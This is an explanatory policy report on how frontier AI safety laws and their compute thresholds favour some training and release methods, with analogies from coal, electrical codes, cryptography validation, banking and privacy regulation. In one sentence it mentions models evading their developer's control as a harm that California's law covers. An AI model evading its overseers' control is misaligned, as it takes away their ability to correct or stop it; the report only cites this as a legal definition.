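# How frontier AI safety standards can advantage particular technical architectures

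## What is a frontier AI safety standard, and which technical choices can it affect?

A frontier AI safety standard is a set of requirements for AI developers, meant to reduce severe harm from frontier models. These are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Some standards are statutes that carry fines, and others are codes that companies choose to sign. The European Union's rules have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027.

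The American state laws target catastrophes. California's statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. EU rules are broader and also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

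A standard with the same wording for every developer can still cost some more than others, because developers build and release their models in different ways. Differential burden here means the extra cost of complying with a rule under one technical approach compared with another, or the impossibility of complying at all.

### How developers release and train their models

A model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

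Developers release models in two main ways. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight even if the code and training data are not public. Others are API providers, which keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send requests to the model and receive answers over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Some companies do both, with different models.

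An API provider keeps custody of its model, so it can still monitor, change or withdraw it after release. An open-weight developer loses this control on release because it cannot recall the copies. This affects safeguards, the measures that limit misuse. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so this safeguard is included in the download, although someone who has the weights can train it away. Input and output filters, account checks and monitoring run on the provider's servers, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out.

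The second set of choices concerns the training recipe, the mix of steps that produces a model's capability:

- Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as well-written answers or specialist material.
- In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, for instance code that passed its tests.
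- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.
- Computation at the time of use comes after training. The finished model reasons at length about a question, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, and so performs better with the same weights.

In this report, "architecture" covers how a model is trained and the form in which it is released, because those are the choices that current safety rules affect. Engineers normally use the word for the internal design of a neural network.

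Regulators often measure training by its total computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. By this rule, training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the two most important thresholds in current law, 10^25 and 10^26.

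### Triggers and obligations

A rule's trigger is the test that decides which models or companies the rule covers, and its obligation is what a covered developer must then do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, treats the choice of threshold as a separate design question. It calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that each one follow from the policy's purpose. It also recommends that legislators be able to change the metric, as well as the cutoff, as the technology changes.

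Training compute is the most common trigger for a standard's requirements. A rule can also use a model's measured capability, its number of users, or the size of the company. Company-size thresholds put the heavier duties on incumbents, the established developers with large revenue and existing safety staff. Spending can also be a trigger. Michigan's pending H.B. 4668, as CSIS describes it, would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on its models in the previous twelve months.

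A standard's triggers and obligations can each burden some developers more than others. A trigger does so when it covers one developer but leaves a competitor outside the rule. An obligation does so when two covered developers have the same duty but only one can carry it out at reasonable cost. These problems need different remedies, because redrafting the duty doesn't bring a rival's model above the threshold, and an open-weight developer that remains above a raised threshold still has the same duty.

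### Four forms of standard

A compute-threshold standard applies once training passes a set amount of computation. California's law, for example, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

An evaluation-based standard depends on tests of what a model can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs US agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". That definition does not include the amount of training compute.

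Process-based standards govern how a company organises its work. For example, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), a voluntary companion to its AI Act, has a commitment on who inside a company answers for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The provider must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

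Disclosure-based standards require a developer to publish information or report it to an authority. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a report that includes the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use.

A compute threshold always determines whether a standard applies, while process and disclosure requirements are obligations for developers the standard covers. Evaluation can serve either purpose. The US order uses a test to decide coverage, and the EU AI Act requires developers to test models it already covers.

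Real laws therefore combine these forms, and California's uses all four. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. If its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. This requirement combines a process obligation with disclosure. It also involves evaluation, because the framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities. A start-up with $100 million of revenue and a model above the compute threshold must publish the basic report and report incidents, but does not need a framework.

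Small details of wording determine how such a law treats each form of release. California's definition of "deploy" covers making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights and opening an API both count. The cybersecurity part of the framework concerns "unreleased model weights", so a developer does not breach it by choosing to publish its weights.

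### The main rules and proposals in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Main obligation | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the EU AI Office | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
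| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | A provider under those duties signs it | Safety framework, assigned risk responsibilities, outside evaluation with exceptions | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
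| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a statement with the state | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also need a safety framework, an annual independent audit and a state filing | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
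| US executive order and its testing framework | NSA designation, based on a classified cyber benchmark | None compulsory; developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Order signed 2 June 2026; participation voluntary |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million; heavier duties for large developers | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also need a safety framework and checks by a licensed verifier every six months | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

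The EU regime is the furthest along. Its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment, but the provisions on general-purpose models kept their timetable, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

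The Code of Practice is voluntary, but the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed it and use it to meet their duties under the Act. The Act's duties are broadly worded, and the Code supplies the detail. For example, the Code calls for outside evaluation, but CSIS notes that providers can forgo it if the model resembles one already considered safe or if they cannot find qualified evaluators.

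In the United States, the states have moved first. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk. Illinois followed on 6 July with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the annual independent audit as the notable addition to the California and New York model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together create a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states. If that is right, any training method that keeps a model below 10^26 operations exempts it from all three laws.

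Federal rules are less settled. The executive order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, and it gave agencies 60 days, until the start of August 2026, to design the voluntary framework. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft closely follows the state laws. The main differences are a revenue floor for even the lighter duties, federal licensing of the outside verifiers, and a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate model development. That bar would most affect the California, New York and Illinois statutes. The Forum also mentions Senator Marsha Blackburn's broader national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

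CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that they are similar in how they govern a model but differ in which models they cover. Nearly all include safety frameworks, their publication, risk assessment and mitigation. The triggers differ enough that a company with ample revenue whose best model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train has the full set of EU duties but none under the three state laws.

Each rule in the table can be assessed by whom it burdens more and whether that difference matches a difference in risk. Suppose a rule required developers to monitor how people use a model after release. An API provider could do this from its own records, but an open-weight developer could not do it at all. Without monitoring, misuse of the open model would probably be harder to notice and stop, so the unequal burden may reflect a real difference in risk. Now suppose two hosted models have the same abilities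 and safeguards, but one was pretrained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the other was distilled from a stronger model using a small fraction of that compute. Under a 10^26 threshold, only the first developer would have any duties, even though the models do not differ in danger.

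## How have earlier safety standards favoured one technology over another?

Safety rules in other industries have favoured some technologies over others in three main ways. Some rules named the method companies had to use. Others required something that one kind of product could easily supply and its competitor could not. A third group imposed a fixed cost, such as the cost of obtaining a licence, which a large company can spread over more sales than a small one. In most of the five cases below, which come from power generation, building, cryptography, banking and online privacy, the favoured technology was not clearly safer.

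### Design standards, performance standards and rivals' costs

A design standard prescribes a method or a component, such as requiring disc brakes on every new car. A performance standard sets a result, such as requiring every new car to stop within 40 metres from a given speed, and lets the company choose how to reach it.

Design standards are easier to enforce than performance standards, because an inspector only has to check that the required part is there. But they shut out every other method, including better ones invented after regulators wrote the rule. Performance standards leave room for competition, provided that regulators can measure the result they care about. However, if only one available technology can reach the required result, a performance standard works like a design standard in practice.

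In the standard economic account, a company might welcome such a rule because it raises rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that this can be profitable even if no rival goes out of business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. The older concern in antitrust law was predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. That is expensive and the reward is uncertain, whereas raising rivals' costs can pay off at once.

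Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. The dominant firm sells whatever demand the rivals leave:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the dominant firm's output, p is the price, D is what buyers want at that price, S is what the rivals supply, and a is the strength of the measure that raises costs. A stronger measure makes the rivals supply less at any given price. If the dominant firm keeps its own output unchanged, it follows that the price rises by

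Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of making one more unit, s is how much more the rivals supply for each extra dollar on the price, and d is how much less buyers purchase. The dominant firm gains if this price rise is larger than the increase in its own average cost.

Suppose s and d are equal, and a rule adds $4 per unit to the rivals' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's. The price then rises by $2, so the dominant firm earns $1 more per unit after paying for compliance, and the rivals earn $2 less. A company that complains about its compliance costs may therefore still be better off with the rule.

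This formula covers costs that grow with output, but many safety costs, such as an annual audit, stay the same however much a company sells. A $1 million audit adds $10 per unit for a firm that sells 100,000 units and 10 cents per unit for one that sells 10 million. Salop and Scheffman note that higher average costs can drive some small firms out and keep others from entering. Hviid and Olczak examined fixed costs in *Raising rivals fixed costs* because most earlier theory had focused on variable costs.

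A rule can have any of these effects without anyone having planned it, so an unequal burden is weak evidence of a motive.

### Scrubbers and low-sulphur coal

American rules for coal-fired power stations moved from a performance standard to something close to a design standard within a decade. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, a harmful gas, in amounts that depend largely on the coal's sulphur content. *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market* (Thomasian, 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that a 500-megawatt plant with no controls could emit about 91,980 tons a year on high-sulphur coal and 7,665 tons on low-sulphur coal. The 1971 federal standard limited new plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of coal burnt. Utilities could choose how to meet this limit, and most bought low-sulphur coal.

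Low-sulphur coal was abundant in the West. Producers of high-sulphur coal, much of it in the Midwest, feared for their sales, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. The revised standard, effective from 1978, kept the old limit and also required every new coal plant to remove between 70 and 90 percent of its sulphur dioxide, even if its coal was clean enough to meet the limit untreated. Scrubbers, which take the gas out of the exhaust, were the main commercial equipment that could do this, so the rule in effect made them compulsory without naming them. Thomasian describes the revision as a deliberate attempt to make high-sulphur coal as attractive to utilities as low-sulphur coal, combined with a wish to promote control technology.

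A rule that requires plants to remove a percentage of their sulphur dioxide can favour a plant that emits more of it. By Thomasian's figures, a plant that burns high-sulphur coal and removes 90 percent of the gas still emits about 9,200 tons a year. A plant that burns low-sulphur coal without a scrubber emits less, but only the first plant would satisfy the 1978 rule.

Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School became the best-known critics of the requirement. The subtitle of their *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (2008 edition) calls the result a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers". According to a summary of their 1980 article in the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, they expected the rule to cost consumers tens of billions of dollars unnecessarily and to leave the air in many populous areas dirtier than other standards would have. Reason's *Political Pollution*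 reports their argument that the air would be dirtier because the strict rule applied only to new plants and made them very expensive, which gave utilities a reason to keep old, much dirtier plants running.

Thomasian's projections for the year 2000 support part of this. New plants would emit 1.6 million tons a year under the 1978 rule, against 4 million if Congress went back to the 1971 limit. New plants would therefore emit 2.4 million tons less under the 1978 rule, but total emissions would fall by only 1.8 million, from 22.8 to 21 million. The remaining sources would thus emit about 0.6 million tons more under the stricter rule, as one would expect if old plants ran for longer. National totals cannot show whether the air in particular cities got worse.

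The scrubber requirement cut pollution, but it was expensive. Thomasian estimated that the extra reduction cost $2,411 per ton, in 1980 dollars. If new plants could trade reductions with old ones, the same national total would cost $550 per ton.

There was also a real safety case for scrubbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1977) argued that they were the best protection for public health because the government was planning a massive shift from oil to coal, and no other widely available process removed as much sulphur dioxide. At a single new plant, a scrubber combined with low-sulphur coal is cleaner than either alone. The expected advantage for Midwestern coal was small. Thomasian projected that 127 million tons of western coal would go east in 2000 under the scrubber rule, compared with 151 million under the 1971 limit, in a national market of about 1.9 billion tons.

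In 1990 Congress instead created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Because the permits covered emissions, a utility could install a scrubber, change its coal or buy permits from another plant. Midwestern utilities turned to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which lower rail rates had made affordable. The agricultural economics magazine Choices (2005) points out that a scrubber requirement would have ruled this out. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) judge that the programme performed well, but they attribute a substantial part of its low cost to the earlier deregulation of the railways. The permit market later collapsed after court decisions and new regulations.

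A regulator can measure the sulphur dioxide leaving a chimney, and the permit market could treat a ton from one plant as equal to a ton from another. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of a frontier AI model, which makes a pure performance standard harder to write. The owner of a power station can add a scrubber ten years after opening it, but a developer cannot add a safeguard to copies of weights that other people already hold. This gives AI regulators a better reason than coal regulators had to require a particular precaution in advance, provided that the precaution works.

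### The vote on plastic conduit

A standard can also favour one technology by listing the products that builders may use. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes the US National Electrical Code, which sets requirements for wiring in buildings, and revises it every three years. The code is influential because governments write it into law. A lawyer told the Supreme Court in 1988 that most states had adopted it line by line.

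Electrical wires run through walls and floors inside tubes called conduit. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, asked the association to add a flexible plastic conduit to the code, where it would compete with steel. The expert panel approved the product in December 1979, but the association's members still had to vote on it at their annual meeting in 1980. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the Department of Justice and the FTC filed in the later lawsuit, reports that Allied Tube, a maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members just before the meeting so that they could outvote the supporters of plastic. Allied alone paid the membership fees and expenses of 155 people, including employees and sales agents. The proposal lost by four votes.

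Indian Head sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million after finding that the packed meeting had subverted the association's consensus procedure and unreasonably restrained trade. The trial judge then dismissed the case. He compared the association to a legislature and held that Allied had lobbied it, which antitrust law allows. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission argued on appeal that this protection covers lobbying a government but not a private organisation. The appeals court reversed the dismissal, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision by 7 votes to 2 on 13 June 1988, as Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc. (1988)* records.

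Steel conduit may have been safer than plastic in one respect. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a Casebriefs summary for law students, mentions a concern that plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The expert panel had still approved the product, and the vote isn't evidence either way, because Allied had recruited people to defeat the proposal. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission accepted that a company may generally present accurate information about the dangers of a competitor's product. A commercial motive does not by itself disprove a safety argument, whether in Allied's case or in today's lobbying over AI.

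The electrical code had much more control over plastic conduit than a list of approved models would have over open-weight models. A factory must make each length of conduit, and an inspector can look at it before the builder closes the wall. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, so the list would bind companies that want to obey the law but have little effect on anyone else.

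### Validating open-source cryptography

FIPS 140 is a series of US government security standards for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. Companies submit a module for testing, and a government programme validates it. IDA, a research institute that works for the US Defense Department, says contractors generally must use validated software to protect sensitive data in federal systems. A supplier without validation therefore loses much of the government market.

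OpenSSL is a free, open-source cryptographic library. Anyone can read, change and share its code, and its developers release corrections often. A FIPS validation applies to a fixed version of a module, installed in a fixed way. According to the certificate record that sec-certs reproduces for one OpenSSL module, any departure from the specified steps for verifying, installing and starting the module makes it non-compliant. The validation programme thus required a stable product, although continual change is one of the main strengths of open-source software.

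OpenSSL's first validation took five years, and the approved code was more than three years old by the time it came through (Schneier, 2007, *OpenSSL Now FIPS 140-2 Certified*). The project had already released a newer version and was developing another. Schneier, a security expert, commented that software development moves faster than certification.

Some of the mismatch came from the standard's origin in hardware. The cryptography blog post *OpenSSL and NSS are FIPS 140 certified. Is the Internet safe now?* gives the example of a requirement, at the standard's higher levels, that keys enter a module only in encrypted form. This makes sense for a sealed device, but for software it may mean encrypting a key on a computer just so that another process on the same computer can decrypt it, which adds work for developers without making the user more secure.

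Money was the other difficulty. In OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-2* (2015), the project's validation manager, Steve Marquess, estimated that a new open-source validation would cost about a third of a million dollars and take two years or more. Only five of the more than 2,400 validations to that point were open-source. A company that sells a closed product can recover the cost from its customers, but IDA notes that federal policy offered no way to pay for validating free software. OpenSSL had relied on several sponsors pooling money for one shared validation, but Marquess said new practices at the government programme made that arrangement unworkable. He also told users that OpenSSL could no longer extend its existing validation to new platforms.

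Marquess was an interested party, so his account of hostile commercial rivals needs some caution. His comparison of validations for identical code is harder to dismiss. Companies obtained "private label" validations of OpenSSL's module under their own names, and he reports that closed-source validations were relatively easy even when the code was exactly the same. The extra burden on the open version therefore could not reflect a difference in the quality of the code. The requirement for a fixed version could even reduce security, since a government user might have to choose between the validated version and a corrected one.

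The barrier was high but could be overcome. A later OpenSSL post describes a new attempt at validation that slipped by almost a year, partly because its intended sponsor, the company SafeLogic, had trouble raising the money. OpenSSL obtained a validation for its 3.0 release in 2022.

The FIPS case resembles open-weight AI more closely than the others do, because anyone can copy OpenSSL's code for free and the project cannot recall old versions. But people who run OpenSSL have a strong reason to install fixes, since its flaws endanger them, while someone who wants to misuse a model has reason to keep the old copy. Frequent public updates therefore work much better against flaws in open-source cryptography than against dangerous abilities in open weights. The case supports a narrower conclusion, that a rule written for sealed products can burden an open one for reasons unrelated to risk.

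### Basel II and the banks that could afford models

Bank regulation shows what can happen when an expensive option is formally open to everyone. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The first international Basel agreement, of 1988, based the requirement on a few broad categories of asset risk. Basel II, introduced in 2007, let banks either keep a standard approach much like the old one or use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed for the loan.

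The models were expensive. A bank had to build an extensive risk-management system, use a model internally for at least three years and persuade the supervisor that it was sound. Many banks ended up with more than 100 models and thousands of parameters. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks, of which only 45 had applied to use the new approach. Those 45 were the largest and made about half of the loans in the data.

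Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, which allowed an unusually clean comparison. For several years, a large bank had some loans under the new approach and others still under the standard one. It estimated default probabilities for both groups, but the estimates lowered its capital requirement only for the first. Behn and colleagues looked for firms that had borrowed from two such banks, with one loan in each group. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year, but the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they counted towards the capital requirement. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

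Several findings suggest that the gap was not an honest error. Interest rates on loans under the new approach were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it. The underestimates were also largest where a bank had most to gain, for example when it was short of capital. The change appeared mainly in loans that banks made after the reform and did not come from revised estimates for existing loans. Behn and colleagues liken this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. They do not allege fraud and say that other interpretations are possible.

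The large banks also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the banks that stayed with the standard approach. Banks could take part only if they could afford the models, and how much they gained depended on their freedom to set their own estimates. A smaller licence fee would have let more banks take part, but it would not have made the estimates more accurate.

Basel II's designers expected banks that used models to manage risk better. The German evidence suggests that the favoured model-based approach was less safe, because new loans issued under it were at least as risky as those under the standard approach but had less capital behind them. If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. Behn and colleagues did not weigh this shortfall against possible benefits,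 such as the additional lending.

An AI rule would run a similar risk if it let a developer's own tests decide how strict the developer's duties were, and the problem would be harder to discover. Researchers can check a bank's forecasts against thousands of loan repayments and defaults each year, but catastrophic misuse of AI is too rare to provide such a record. A bank also keeps its loans on its books, and the supervisor can demand more capital the next year if the forecasts prove too optimistic. There is no similar remedy for a mistaken assessment of an open-weight model once the model has been released.

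### The GDPR and the vendors that websites kept

In the last case, privacy, the advantage came partly from customers' choices. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The regulation limits how companies collect and share personal data. Among other things, companies must audit their data processing and respect people's rights to see and erase their data. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue. A large company can spread much of the compliance work over more business than a small one can.

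A typical website relies on outside technology vendors for advertising, visitor statistics, videos and links to social media. The visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly, so researchers can see which vendors a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites had cut their connections to vendors by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Much of that increase came from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook.

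| Change compared with the period before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all categories | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration, all categories | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because it offers a better product or because it seems less likely to cause legal trouble. Users do not appear to have driven the rise in concentration, which occurred whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent. Fear of fines may have mattered, since sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. This makes sense if a company risks a penalty on its worldwide revenue for the sake of a few European customers.

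The size and duration of the effect are less certain than its direction. Use of vendors had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the regulation, so the fall in the first week is more reliable than the end-of-year figures. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, so the recovery may have happened because websites stopped expecting enforcement. The study found that large vendors gained market share for a time, but it had no price data and so could not show whether customers paid more.

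It is also unclear whether privacy improved. Fewer connections mean that fewer companies receive a visitor's data, at least while the reduction lasts. But concentration rose most among vendors that process personal data, so a larger share of the remaining data went to the biggest collectors. Large companies did not always comply with privacy rules either. France's data protection authority fined Google €100 million in December 2020 over its use of cookies, the small files that identify a browser, and in January 2022 it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million.

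A website can remove a vendor in a day and bring it back six months later, which helps explain why the overall effect disappeared so quickly. Businesses that use AI through an API can switch suppliers in much the same way, so a new AI rule could cause a similar brief rush towards large providers. Publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse, as is handing over personal data. Once a vendor has copied the data, the website has no sure way to get it back, so the GDPR requires many of its conditions to be met before the transfer. The website does at least know which vendors it has chosen, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot know everyone who will eventually hold a copy.

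## Which models does a training-compute threshold catch, and which does it miss?

Nobody can measure an AI model's danger directly, so most frontier AI laws use the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy. Models of similar ability can need very different amounts of compute, depending on how their developers built them. A compute threshold therefore favors training methods that need less compute, whatever duties the law attaches to it.

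### How to estimate training compute

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights that help process each text fragment, or token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

The six counts the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The training program then compares the prediction with the real next token and works back through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about four operations per weight, two to carry the error to the previous layer and two to calculate how the weight should change. Using a finished model requires only the forward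 pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparisons between tokens in a long text.

A dense model uses all its weights to process every token, so N is its total number of weights. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, divides much of its network into parts and sends each token through only a few of them, so N is the number of weights active for each token.

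DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is sparse. It has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model of the same total size, with the same data, would have needed

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

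Training the sparse model took a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while training the dense one would have taken six times the threshold. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to train the sparse model on about 450 trillion tokens, 30 times as much text as it used.

Some of this gap reflects a real difference, because the dense model would probably be more capable. But a sparse model of this kind performs much better than a dense model with 37 billion weights, even though the formula gives both the same training compute. Sparse designs thus yield more capability for each operation that the law counts. They also cost less to train and run, so developers have good reason to adopt them regardless of the threshold. The fact that a model falls below it therefore isn't evidence that the developer was trying to avoid regulation.

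### What each law counts

The formula describes a single training run, but modern training methods involve a good deal of other computation. California's statute, as archived by AGORA, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so changing the number format does not exempt a model. The EU's AI Act is broader. Its introductory recitals count computation used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

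| Computation | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | Recipe that gains if a law leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted | None, since every recipe includes one |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Heavy later training on a modest base |
| Generating synthetic training data | Not mentioned | Counted | Training on text written by other models |
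| Training the teacher model in distillation | Not mentioned | Not named | Distillation |
| Training and running reward models | Not mentioned | Not named | Reinforcement learning |
| Computation at the time of use | Not counted | Not counted | Long reasoning and repeated attempts |

Even a law that counts every stage of training gives each operation equal weight. Venkat Somala, Anson Ho and Séb Krier object to this in a 2025 essay for the research institute Epoch AI. The essay was a joint project with writers from Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how these laws work. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 50 and 95 percent.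 The best guess in the essay is that the extra training took less than 10 percent of the compute used for pretraining, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

Some of that improvement came from letting o1-high reason for longer when it answered, so the comparison overstates the effect of training. But a developer that puts more of its compute into reinforcement learning can still get a more capable model with the same total compute counted under the law. The mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning mattered less when the EU drafted its Act, because pretraining then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. By the time of the essay, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining.

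Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case. The difference between the European and Californian texts would matter most for a model near a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate the data. A law with a 10^26 threshold would cover the model if it counted both, as the European text does, but not if it followed a narrow reading of California's wording.

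Distillation creates a much larger gap. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active weights was trained on 40 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then generates 1 trillion tokens of training data at 2 FLOP per active weight per token, which takes 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion weights on this data and 9 trillion tokens of other text takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the generation of the synthetic data, the student's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. The teacher's own training used over 40 times as much compute, and neither the Californian nor the European text explicitly includes it in the student's total.

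DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, retained 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer weights and about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. It was small by today's standards, and the same ratio may not hold for frontier models. But large developers do use distillation. Meta trained its small and medium Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth.

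Curl (2025) warns in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a developer could bypass the law by training a large teacher and distilling it into a small student with frontier capabilities. California's wording limits this somewhat. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it never sells that model. A large frontier developer's safety framework must also cover risks from using the teacher internally, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. The student still doesn't need a transparency report, because that requirement applies only to models above the threshold.

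A company that distils someone else's model can escape a training-compute threshold entirely. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, which CSIS links to the alarm over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. The final law does not mention distillation. CSIS suggests that legislators saw that a clause naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

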